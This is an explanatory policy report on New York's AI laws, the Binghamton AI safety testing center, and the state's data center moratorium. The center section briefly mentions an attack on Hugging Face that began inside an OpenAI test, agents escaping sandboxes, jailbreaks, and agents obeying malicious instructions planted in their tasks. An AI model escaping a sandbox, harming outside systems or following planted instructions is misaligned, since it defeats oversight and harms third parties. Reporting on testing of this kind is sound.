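None of this was close to passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees, with no further action by September. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the Senate negotiators' draft, which became public that month, would put a duty of care on AI companies. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's gravest risks before the midterms. Trahan released an updated summary on 19 November, but the full text was still to come, according to Targeted News Service. A day later, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI*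 (2026) described Senate Democrats debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, and the RAISE Act will be in force by the time their sponsors start again.

### What happened after Europe regulated data

Economists have studied whether regulation reduces investment, using better data than are yet available for New York. The best-known case is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It governs how companies handle personal data, and it also applies to companies outside Europe that serve people there.

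*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. It used the American deals to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law, and treated the difference between the two trends as the law's effect. It found that the number of weekly deals in Europe fell 17.6% relative to America, and the amount raised in an average deal fell 39.6%.

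Those are large effects, but the data ended only a few months after the law took effect, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. American companies with European customers also had to comply, so the comparison group was partly regulated too.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) looked at products instead of money, studying 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave. The arrival of new apps fell by half. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so losing thousands that look unpromising can mean losing a few that people would have valued. Comparisons are difficult in this study too, because an app made anywhere might have European users and so be subject to the law.

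Both studies support the American Innovators Network's general point that rules can reduce the number of small companies, but they are much weaker evidence against the RAISE Act. The GDPR can apply to a two-person company with an email list, and its maximum fine is 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. The RAISE Act's heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and a first fine can be at most 0.2% of their revenue. The NY AI Act would be a closer match to the GDPR because it has wide coverage and allows private lawsuits.

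Forecasts from interested groups deserve more caution than these studies do. Evans and Langworthy cited a Common Sense Institute estimate that Colorado's law could mean 40,000 fewer jobs by 2030. Colorado postponed the law and then set about replacing it, so no one will be able to test that estimate.

### New York's place in the AI business

A month after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Pena, speaking for a leading business group, described an AI industry that was moving into New York, with new investment "arriving in force". Pena said that the state attracted more than $10 billion in AI venture capital in 2025, second in the country, and that the New York metropolitan area had more than 45,000 AI workers, the second-largest pool in North America.

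The venture figure weakens the claim of an exodus, but it does not show that the law was harmless. It covers all of 2025, and the legislature passed the bill in June, so it can't show whether investment sped up or slowed down afterward. Some investors would also have committed their money before they heard of the bill.

California is home to most of the leading American AI companies and regulated frontier models before New York did. If strict rules drove business away quickly, California should be the first state to lose it. But the concentration of companies may have led to the rules, since a state with many AI companies has more reason to regulate them. Heavily regulated states could also rank at the top while slowly losing business to other states.

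A useful test would compare new leases, job postings and venture deals each quarter from about 2023 in New York, California and a state such as Texas, whose 2025 AI law is much narrower. Suppose AI job postings rose 50% in New York after June 2025, 60% in California and 70% in Texas. New York could correctly report a boom even as its critics correctly reported a relative decline. These figures wouldn't show whether state rules caused the gap, because Texas might have gained from cheap land or from one company's decision to expand there.

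Each measure also has its own weakness. A single funding deal can be large enough to hide any effect of a state law. In March 2025, San Francisco-based OpenAI announced a $40 billion round, roughly four times the figure Pena gave for all of New York that year. Offices change slowly because a company with years left on a lease is likely to stay whatever it thinks of New York's laws. OpenAI leased about 90,000 square feet in Manhattan's Puck Building in 2024, before Bores introduced the RAISE Act. Job postings respond faster, but AI companies have been hiring almost everywhere, and that growth can hide a modest deterrent effect.

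Predictions that the RAISE Act will drive companies away can be partly tested before it takes effect in January. Companies have known the final terms since December 2025, so those that wanted to avoid the law could have started to leave. If they haven't, that is evidence against the strongest predictions. It would be much weaker evidence about what a harsher law would do, because the final act requires much less than the June bill did.

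The main problem with this argument is that moving an office does little to help a developer, which can escape the RAISE Act only by withholding its model from New Yorkers. Companies sometimes withhold products from a regulated market. Meta kept its social network Threads out of the European Union for about five months in 2023, citing the difficulty of complying with new rules. If a frontier developer blocked New Yorkers from a new model, that would be stronger evidence for the critics than a dozen office moves to New Jersey.

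Internal research may be the exception, since using an unreleased model in a New York office could give a company more duties. A developer might keep renting space in the city for its sales staff and lawyers but move its researchers elsewhere, and the total number of jobs might hardly change.

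## Can the Binghamton center test AI companies independently?

Governor Hochul wants the new center at Binghamton University to find out whether AI developers' models are safe, and she calls it independent. Its independence depends on who pays for the work, who grants access to the models, whom else the researchers work for, and who decides what they publish. A laboratory might take no money from AI companies and still need their permission for its most important tests.

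### More than 80 researchers who stay where they are

The center is more like a network than a laboratory. More than 80 researchers will contribute from their home institutions, using Empire AI's machines, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026), which relayed a notice from Columbia University. Hell Gate's word "employ" was therefore imprecise. The center's budget also makes full-time employment unlikely. At roughly $200,000 a year each for salary and benefits, 80 full-time scientists would cost $16 million a year and exhaust the center's $30 million gift in less than two years.

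How much time each professor will give the center matters more than how many professors are involved, but the accounts of the launch don't include it. If 80 professors each spend half a day a week on the center's work, it has the equivalent of eight full-time researchers. National recruitment should eventually give the center some staff of its own.

The center's two interim co-directors also have other jobs. Greg Morrisett is dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell's graduate campus in Manhattan, and Jeannette Wing is Columbia's executive vice president for research. Keswani (2026) reports in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety* that Wing wants to make sure that AI "will do no harm".

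The center's role has grown since it was planned for one campus. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, written before the November launch, described technical tools to make AI safe in daily life and gave examples of faculty research, including detecting AI-generated content, studying online hate speech and building robots to help visually impaired people. The university's *AI Responsibility and Research* page lists new safety techniques, recruitment and links with Empire AI as the main priorities. Neither page commits the center to testing any company's models.

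By November, the emphasis had shifted to testing. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) described researchers examining whether AI systems can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. Tom Secunda had already spoken in January of research that can "test systems", but the center has had less than a year to turn from a campus research project into a statewide testing body.

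### Safety frameworks, at the state's request

Reports differ on whether the center will review companies' safety frameworks. Hell Gate treated the review as settled. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), which quotes Politico's account of the launch, says only that Hochul's office "hopes" the researchers will scrutinize the frameworks. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* says the center will work with DIGIT "at the state's request". This wording is the most specific of the three and suggests that the center will review frameworks when asked, rather than routinely check every company.

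The state's request matters mainly for the confidential incident reports and risk summaries, which DIGIT may share with other government bodies. Any professor can already download and criticize the public versions of the frameworks. Binghamton is a state university and could plausibly count as a government body, but the center's co-director at Columbia, which is private, might not be entitled to read the confidential documents.

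Officials would also choose which companies to refer. If the governor were courting a company, DIGIT could fail to refer it without breaking any rule, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Publishing the names of referred companies, without confidential details, would make such omissions easier to notice.

### Access to the models

Testers can have several levels of access to a model. The lowest is the public interface, which any paying customer can use. This is enough to find out whether a cleverly worded request can get a chatbot to help with a crime, or how often an agent fails to follow its instructions. The center can already run these tests on any model on sale.

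Testers need many runs to find rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $5 a run, that would cost $15,000, which the center can afford. But companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to defeat their safeguards, and a company can close the account of a researcher who tries. In 2024 a large group of AI researchers publicly asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing.

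Testers can answer some questions only with a version of the model that has no safeguards. If a public model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, a tester can find out whether it is capable of explaining only by removing the refusals. This matters because a thief who stole the model's weights could remove the refusals too. For a closed model, only the developer can supply such a version, and New York law gives the center no right to one. When the Office of Governor Hochul announced the center in January, it named no developer that had agreed to help, and the accounts of the November launch mention none either.

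Testers could learn still more from a company's internal records. Training data can show whether a model was trained on the test questions, which would inflate its score. Logs can show what a company's agents have done. Morrisett wants to stop agents from escaping their sandboxes, and an outside tester can try to provoke an escape but would need the logs to find out whether one had already happened. The center's most likely source of such information is DIGIT, which will receive summaries and incident reports rather than the logs themselves.

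Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so researchers can run these models on their own machines, remove the safeguards and publish the results without anyone's permission. The center could begin by testing these models in January. But the leading American developers keep their strongest models closed, so these tests would miss many of the models that New York's lawmakers worry about most.

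### Hochul's claim about computing power

At the launch, Hochul said that the scientists would have "the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector" and that "Nobody can top this." The claim is wrong by a wide margin. Empire AI's main machine, Beta, cost $40 million. If all of that went to Nvidia chips at roughly $40,000 each, with nothing spent on storage or networking, it would buy 1,000 chips. El Capitan, a federal supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 comparable processors made by AMD. Even if each of Beta's chips did three times as much AI work as one of El Capitan's, El Capitan would have about 15 times Beta's capacity.

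El Capitan is used mainly for classified work on nuclear weapons, so Hochul may have meant only machines that academics can use, but the claim would still be false. University scientists can compete for time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which has more than 37,000 graphics processors. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has more than 5,400 Nvidia chips and is another counterexample if "anywhere" includes other countries.

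The Binghamton center will have to do its early work on Empire AI's existing machines because the next one, Gamma, will not be ready soon. BTPM's *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB’s North Campus* (2026) reports that Hochul broke ground on Gamma's building on 19 November and said that the state's AI initiative aims for good rather than profit. Her office had expected Gamma to be complete by the end of 2027, but University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026) says the 46,000-square-foot facility is now expected to be operational in late summer 2028. The two dates may not conflict, since builders can finish a building months before its computers run.

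Empire AI may have enough computing power, because testing a model takes far less than training one. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the size of Empire AI makes little difference. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory and fits on a single server with eight recent Nvidia chips. Waiting time is a more practical problem. Beta opened with a long waiting list, so Empire AI would need a rule for urgent safety tests that must finish before a model's release.

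### Staff and secure facilities

The center plans to study fields including the mathematical limits of AI, hardware security, biosecurity and formal verification, which means proving that a system behaves as its designers specified. Wing is interested in "swarms of autonomous agents" and how to detect when they are about to do harm. This is a strong research program, and most of the participants are professional researchers.

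The center will need a core of full-time engineers for routine testing, to build the test environments, maintain them and repeat the tests whenever a company changes its model. Professors earn more credit for inventing a test than for running it on a tenth model. Urgent work is also hard to fit around a teaching schedule, and the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only a few days. AI companies can pay good engineers far more than a state university can. The size of any such team at the center is unknown.

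Dangerous tests also need a secure facility. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test at OpenAI, and a university that ran similar tests carelessly could cause a similar accident. A developer that lent the center an unprotected model would want an isolated network, strict access controls, and protection against theft. Binghamton plans to house the center temporarily in a building on Vestal Parkway while it seeks state money for a permanent one. The other researchers will log in from campuses across the state, which makes it easier to attract experts but also makes confidential material harder to protect. Neither of the university's two pages describes any secure facilities.

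### Who pays

Binghamton's FAQ describes the $30 million private gift as "operating dollars" for the center's leadership, faculty researchers and research. Public capital is for the building and equipment. In January, Hochul's office presented $25 million as a SUNY investment, while the FAQ called it "proposed" and credited Hochul and the legislature. The state has since added operating support too, but the accounts of the launch don't give the amount.

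According to the published figures, donors pay for most of the staff, so a governor who disliked a finding could not stop the scientists' work simply by cutting the state budget. The governor would still have some influence through the permanent building, which depends on state money. The donors' influence will grow as the center spends the $30 million and has to ask for more.

Hochul's office named only one donor, Secunda, who graduated from Binghamton in 1976 and earned a master's degree there in 1979. It also thanked a "broader group of donors" without naming them, so outsiders can't check whether any of them owns a large stake in a company the center might test.

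Secunda also chairs Empire AI's board, so one person has influence over both the center's main source of money and its computers. Hochul's office calls him the board's "independent Chair", presumably because he does not work for a member university. That would not make him independent of a center he helps to fund. If Empire AI had to choose between a test in Binghamton and a cancer study in Manhattan, he would have an obvious interest in the decision. He could address this conflict by staying out of decisions about the center's share of computing time.

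He is a less worrying donor than an AI executive would be. Bloomberg, which he co-founded, uses AI in its products but is not known as a frontier developer. BloombergGPT, a language model it described in 2023, took roughly 1.7 × 10^23 operations to train, and the RAISE Act's threshold is nearly 600 times higher. As a user of AI, Bloomberg would benefit from honest tests. His private investments and those of the unnamed donors could still matter.

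### Whom else the researchers work for

In his main job as dean of Cornell Tech, Morrisett develops ways for the school to work with companies and early-stage investors, according to QS's short profile *Greg Morrisett*. Wing was a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research before moving to Columbia in 2017. Microsoft develops its own models and has invested heavily in OpenAI. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, agreed in 2020 to put $5 million over five years into an AI research center at Columbia's engineering school.

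Ties like these are normal among senior computer scientists, and they aren't evidence that either co-director would protect a company. They also give the co-directors useful knowledge of how large laboratories work. But Wing is responsible for research across Columbia, and Morrisett for a whole campus, so a harsh finding about a company could cost either university a grant unrelated to AI safety.

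The center intends to have its own industry partners. The FAQ allows joint projects with companies if they fit its "mission of ethical AI". Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* announced an invitation-only meeting for 12–14 November, starting two days after the launch, where industry partners would join academics and officials. The center, Secunda and the state were to pay for it. Testers need to talk to developers, at least to learn how their systems work, but when a meeting is closed, outsiders can't see which companies came or what they discussed.

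The FAQ does not say whether the center will accept grants from companies it tests or whether its researchers may consult for them. Free use of a company's models deserves the same attention as cash. A developer's gift of $500,000 in testing credits, for example, would lower the center's costs, but the developer could decline to renew the credits after a bad report.

Universities require their researchers to report outside income, but each has its own rules, and most reports go to the employer, not the public. For a center spread over many campuses, one public register of grants, consulting fees and shareholdings would be more useful. A sensible rule would also bar anyone a developer has paid in the past year or two from testing that developer's models. This would shrink the pool of experts, a real drawback in a field where companies employ or fund so many of them.

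### Who can hold back a result

Hochul's office promises independence, and Secunda said the center can "give public officials evidence they can use". Neither the FAQ nor the center's list of priorities includes a publication policy, so the public might not see that evidence.

The best protection so far comes from the universities. SUNY's policies promise its faculty freedom of research, and professors with tenure are hard to dismiss. The network also helps, because the governor appoints most of SUNY's trustees but not Columbia's. If officials pressed Binghamton to suppress a finding, a co-author at Columbia could still publish it.

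Academic freedom does not protect researchers' right to publish what they have agreed to keep secret. A company that lends out an unprotected model will usually want to read the paper before it is published. Thirty days to fix a security flaw and remove trade secrets would be reasonable. A clause requiring the company's consent would let it block publication, and the public might never learn about the test. The center could guard against this by announcing each test when it starts and refusing any contract that lets a company block the results.

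Work for DIGIT raises a similar problem. A researcher who reads a confidential incident report can't publish its contents, and may have trouble proving that a later paper did not draw on it. This could limit what the best-informed researchers write about a company. Separate teams for DIGIT's requests and public research would help, but a center with the equivalent of eight full-time scientists might not have enough people for both.

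SUNY's record is another reason to put such rules in writing. In September, Clark reported that separate audits by the state comptroller's office had found AI governance lacking at SUNY and in New York City's government. The SUNY audit is awkward for the Binghamton center because SUNY, its parent institution, may soon help judge whether AI companies govern their own models properly. But AI governance usually refers to how an organization controls its own use of AI, so the audit is no evidence that Binghamton's scientists would test models badly.

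### What British and American testers can get

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, already do this kind of work. Neither has relied on a law requiring developers to hand over their models.

| | Binghamton center | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | State University of New York | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department |
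| Who grants access to closed models | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Basis for that access | No agreement named at the launch | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary agreements, the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 |
| Tests before a model's release | Unknown | Yes, for some models | Yes, for some models |

Voluntary access can be extensive. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given the British testers versions of its models without safeguards, and unpublished details of how those safeguards worked. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI's staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an attacker take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that cooperation makes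 products safer, but the account came from OpenAI, and companies are more willing to publicize flaws they have fixed than flaws they haven't.

The national bodies can also offer companies more in return, because they can draw on government experts in nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, some of whose knowledge is classified. New York has no equivalent, but the RAISE Act gives companies a modest reason to cooperate, since large developers must report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A company might invite the center in so that it could report a credible evaluation, but it could equally choose a private evaluator that asked for less.

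CAISI has shown that a public body can do extensive testing without a company's consent. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI ran the models on its own servers and compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

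The numbers were useful to anyone choosing a model, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department promotes American business, presented them as proof that American AI dominates. Even if the measurements are sound, a buyer in another country could wonder whether CAISI would have published an equally damaging result about an American company. Hochul's center would face the same suspicion if her office announced its findings. The center could repeat the DeepSeek test on newer open-weight models without anyone's permission, and its researchers could publish the results, methods and funding under their own names.

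## Data centers: what New York gains, pays and has paused

Data centers, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI models, are the only part of the AI business that New York has partly stopped. On 14 July 2026 Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, the first statewide data center moratorium in the country. The RAISE Act mostly requires companies to produce documents, but the moratorium can stop a company from building a data center. It is the clearest case of the state turning away AI investment, so it matters how much money New York gave up.

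### What Hochul's order pauses

The order covers data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts (MW) of electricity or more, about the average demand of 60,000 New York homes. It directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to stop processing certain discretionary permits, which officials can refuse after weighing a project's effects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among them.

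According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the pause applies to any application, for a new building or an expansion, that the DEC had not declared complete by 14 July. Whether construction had started makes no difference, so a developer that had already broken ground could not get a permit if its application had not been declared complete.

The pause ends when the Department of Public Service, the state's utility regulator, finishes an environmental study of the whole industry. The study must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and the department must take public comments and hold a hearing. Hochul has spoken of a pause of about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline. A governor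 could also end the pause early by rescinding the order.

The order exempts Empire AI and data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. DLA Piper notes that it does not pause local permits. Because the order pauses only discretionary state permits, a project that needs none of them can proceed.

Hochul also used the order to prepare for the end of the pause. She gave Empire State Development 60 days to write a guide for towns negotiating with developers over local hiring, infrastructure and community funds. The Department of Public Service must consider making data centers pay for grid upgrades in advance, cut their use when power is short, and contribute to an insurance pool. Neither the guide nor these proposals bind developers yet.

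The order cites requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts (12,000 MW) of data centers to New York's grid as of May 2026. More than 8 gigawatts of that joined the queue in 2025. The state uses a little over 30 gigawatts at its summer peak. Less capacity will be built than has been requested, because developers often apply at several sites and then drop most of them. New York is a small market. Virginia, the largest, had 11,275 MW of data centers in operation, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

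### The broader bill

The legislature had acted first, passing the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June. The bill was sponsored by Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Barrett and passed the Senate 43 to 17, according to TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers*. Hochul was noncommittal. "It's not a statewide approach necessarily," she said, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*, though she added that she was looking at the issue intensely. Six weeks later she imposed a statewide pause of her own. Her staff said that an order was the fastest route and that she was still working with lawmakers, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).

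The table compares DLA Piper's description of the order with the text of the New York State Senate bill, the *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026).

| | Hochul's order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| What the state may not issue | Certain discretionary DEC permits | Any new DEC approval |
| Projects under way | Exempt if the application was complete by 14 July | Exempt if construction starts by the day the bill becomes law |
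| Length | Until the state finishes its study | One year |
| Grid costs | Regulators must consider ways to protect other customers | Large data centers must bear all the costs of serving them |
| Renewable power | Regulators may require support for new clean supply | From 5 MW: a third from 2030, two-thirds from 2035, 90% from 2040 |
| Host communities | A guide for negotiations | A program that large data centers must fund |
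| Construction labor | Part of the negotiating guide | From 5 MW: prevailing wages and apprenticeships |

The order could be stricter than the bill in one respect. If Hochul signed the bill on 15 December, its pause would end in December 2027, but the state would have until June 2028 to finish the environmental report the bill requires. Permits could therefore resume six months before the report meant to guide them. The order avoids this by tying the end of its pause to the end of its study.

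The bill's permanent rules would matter more than its one-year pause. Utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class, with their own rates for electricity, gas and water, and could not shift the cost of serving them onto households. Regulators would also have to charge data centers for any rise in energy prices that the data centers cause. That rise is hard to measure, because someone has to estimate what prices would have been without them. The new rates would have to be fully in place by June 2030.

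By early December Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill. According to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, it had not yet reached her desk on 2 December, when Gonzalez spoke at a rally. In July the law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, thought a veto likely by the end of the year because the order had taken the bill's place. Hochul could instead sign the bill in exchange for amendments, as she did with the RAISE Act. Forty-three senators voted for it, one more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the Assembly would also have to vote to override.

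### A conditional welcome, and its critics

Hochul does not oppose data centers themselves. At the signing, she said that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", a drained water supply or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). In September, she said that towns that choose to host a data center should receive substantial benefits, and that developers should supply their own power or pay more toward the grid. *Hochul expands AI oversight, but data center moratorium gaps remain* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026) summarized those remarks and noted that they were goals, not yet enforceable requirements.

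Supporters of the bill want the terms in law. In the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, Gonzalez argued that large technology companies had been writing their own rules for data centers, with little accountability for the local effects. Mayor Mamdani took her side on 19 October. Yildirim (2026), in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York’s Data Center Moratorium*, reports that he answered "yes" when the actress Ilana Glazer asked him at an event in Manhattan whether he would press Hochul to sign the bill. Mamdani also complained that talk of an arms race with China pushes humane concerns aside. The mayor has no vote on state law, so his support mainly makes a veto politically riskier.

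Business groups object most to the bill's permanent rules. Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State called them "expansive and unworkable mandates" in a memo quoted in Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. The rule on energy prices supports Pokalsky's objection, because a developer can't budget for a charge that depends on a yearly estimate of its effect on the market.

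The building trades object only to the pause. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, said his members had trained for years to build and maintain data centers. "We want these jobs," he told Inside Climate News. The bill's wage and apprenticeship rules would make those jobs better once building resumed, so his complaint is about a year of lost work. A developer might respond that a year's delay can cause a project to move to Ohio permanently.

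### The governor's race

Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, promised to repeal the moratorium. The promise was credible because a new governor could have rescinded the order without the legislature's approval. Yildirim reported that supporters of the bill worried about that possibility. Blakeman and Hochul also disagreed about why energy costs were rising and how much say communities should have over data centers.

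Hochul made the moratorium the subject of a September advertisement, which Krichevsky described as a bet that the pause was good politics amid a backlash against AI. On 3 November she "soundly defeated" Blakeman, according to a caption published with *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* (Lewis, 2026).

Hochul's landslide shows that the moratorium did not keep her from winning, but not that data centers decided the election, because a landslide has many causes and the two candidates differed on much else. Her win removed the most immediate threat to the order. She can still withdraw it herself, and she has less to fear from voters for doing so now that the election is over.

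### Auburn and Lansing

Towns have tried to restrict projects that the state's order doesn't cover. Auburn, a small city in the Finger Lakes region of upstate New York, adopted its own moratorium for this reason. A 30 MW data center, for example, falls below the order's threshold, even though it would use as much electricity as all the homes in a city larger than Auburn. The bill's pause would cover it.

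Lansing, a town on Cayuga Lake near Ithaca, faces a much bigger project. TeraWulf, a data center developer that started in bitcoin mining, wants to redevelop the site of the former Milliken coal plant. readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026), a press release from the project's opponents, put the project's size at 300 MW and said it was unclear whether Hochul's moratorium would affect it. The project is six times the size threshold, so the answer depends on whether it needs a discretionary DEC permit for which the application was still incomplete on 14 July. The bill would be clearer because it covers every new approval, but it exempts changes to existing permits, and an old power plant site may have some.

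Lansing's town board first considered regulating data centers, but by the end of September most members had come to doubt that the industry belonged in the town, according to *Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point* (2026). TeraWulf went to court, alleging that the town had mishandled public records requests and broken open meetings rules, as *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026) reported. *Lansing could ban data centers tonight after packed public hearing* (2026) described competing arguments about the environment and the economy at the crowded hearing on 17 November, and reported that the Planning Board neither endorsed nor opposed the ban.

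The next day the Town Board voted 3 to 2 to prohibit data centers and cryptocurrency mines, but that may not have been enough. Under New York law, a formal protest by the owners of a fifth of the affected land raises the majority needed for a zoning change to three-quarters, which on a board of five means four votes. TeraWulf submitted a protest, and the town's lawyers were still checking whether it qualified when FingerLakes1.com published *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026). "Land does not vote, people do," Ben Basem, one of the opponents, said in the press release. The rule is meant to protect owners from a bare majority that wants to restrict their property, but here it could let a few owners block a ban that most of the board supports.

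TeraWulf kept campaigning. At its open house on 1 December, residents asked about the lake and cooling system, according to *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026). The ban may still have been one vote short.

### Who would gain and who would pay

A large data center brings temporary construction work, a small permanent staff and a valuable building to tax. It also needs a lot of power and often receives public help. Governments may waive sales tax on the servers or accept reduced payments in place of property tax. The state-owned New York Power Authority sells discounted electricity, much of it from hydroelectric dams, to companies that promise jobs. The legislature's bill would require the state to add up all this help, including the discounted power.

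The table illustrates the possible gains and costs of the Lansing project. Only the 300 MW is a reported figure. The other figures are based on round assumptions chosen to show which items are large, and they don't forecast what TeraWulf would pay or receive.

| Item | Assumption | Amount | Who gains, who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs | 150 jobs at $100,000 | $15 million a year in wages, about $750,000 of it in state income tax | Workers and the state gain |
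| Property tax | Building valued at $600 million, taxed at 2.5% | $15 million a year | The town, county and schools gain |
| Sales tax exemption | $7.5 billion of servers, 8% tax | $600 million, once | The company gains; the state and local governments go without |
| Discounted public power | 1 cent off each kilowatt-hour | $21 million a year | The company gains; other possible users of the cheap power lose |
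| Higher power prices | 0.1 cent on each kilowatt-hour sold statewide | $150 million a year | Power plant owners gain; electricity customers pay |

The power figures are based on the data center running at 80% of capacity. It would then use 2.1 million megawatt-hours a year, as much as about 290,000 homes. Tompkins County, which includes Lansing, has a little over 40,000 households.

On these assumptions, the sales tax exemption is worth $4 million for each permanent job, compared with about $17,400 per job for the tax credits for the materials laboratory in Brooklyn. The company would also replace its servers every five years or so, and an exemption would apply each time. But New York loses the $600 million only if TeraWulf would have built in Lansing without the exemption. If the company would otherwise have gone to a state that does not tax servers, New York could never have collected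 the money.

Hochul seems to doubt that the exemptions are worth the cost. In July she was discussing with lawmakers how to end the sales tax break and other data center subsidies, the Rockland County Business Journal reported. Ending them takes legislation, so she can't do it by order.

Construction would help Nadeau's members more than the permanent jobs would. If building took 1,000 workers two years, they would do as much work as the 150 permanent employees would in about 13 years. The construction workers would pay roughly $10 million in state income tax over the two years.

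Higher power prices could be the largest cost, and the hardest to see. In New York's wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed at a given hour sets the price that the others receive. The Lansing project would raise the state's electricity use by about 1.4%, so costlier plants would run more often. A rise of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour would cost a typical household about $7 a year, which gives it little reason to attend a hearing in Lansing. Statewide, the same rise would cost ten times the property tax in the table. The town, its county and its schools would share that tax, while Lansing's residents would pay only a tiny part of the higher bills. Accepting a data center can therefore benefit a town even if it hurts the state as a whole.

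The grid connection adds a separate risk. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on new lines and a substation, expecting to recover the money from the data center over 30 years. If the data center closes after five, the utility will ask its other customers to pay most of the rest. Payment in advance or an insurance pool prevents this, which is why Hochul's order includes both. Requiring developers to bring new power supply would instead address the price of electricity, because added supply can offset added demand. If Hochul made these terms binding, they would therefore answer much of the case against the Lansing project.

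Water use depends on the design. Evaporative cooling for a data center this size would take more than two million gallons of water on an average day. A closed-loop system recirculates its coolant and needs only small top-ups, but it must still release the heat. Fans that blow the heat into the air use electricity and make noise. Releasing it into Cayuga Lake would warm the water, and the legislature's bill would have the state measure the temperature of the water that data centers take in and discharge. Residents were right to ask about the cooling system, because a data center that uses little water can still make noise or warm the lake.

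### AI business without the data centers

A halt to large data centers in New York does not stop New Yorkers from using or selling AI. When an analyst at a Manhattan bank asks a chatbot a question, the model can run in Virginia. The signal takes about five milliseconds to travel there and back through optical fiber, while the model may take several seconds to answer. Training depends even less on location, since no customer is waiting for a reply. A start-up in Brooklyn can rent computers in Ohio without hiring anyone there.

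Wall Street's income from AI deals doesn't depend on local data centers either. Some financial firms do need machines close by, because their trading programs compete over millionths of a second. These facilities are usually well under 50 MW, so the order would not apply to them, but the bill's 20 MW threshold could cover a few.

The moratorium is weaker evidence than it first appears that Hochul is willing to give up AI money. In the Lansing example, with the servers exempt from sales tax, the state would collect about $750,000 a year in income tax from the permanent staff, plus the $10 million during construction. Corporate taxes might add something. The town, its schools and the building trades would lose more than the state. Hochul could therefore pause the data centers at little cost to the state budget, and she expected the pause to win her votes.

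When a data center moves from New York to Virginia or Ohio, people there live with the power plants, noise and water use, while New York keeps much of the office work. Those states also collect the property tax, which some of their towns want. But their residents have started to object too, and if enough of those objections succeeded, New York's AI firms would pay more for computing.
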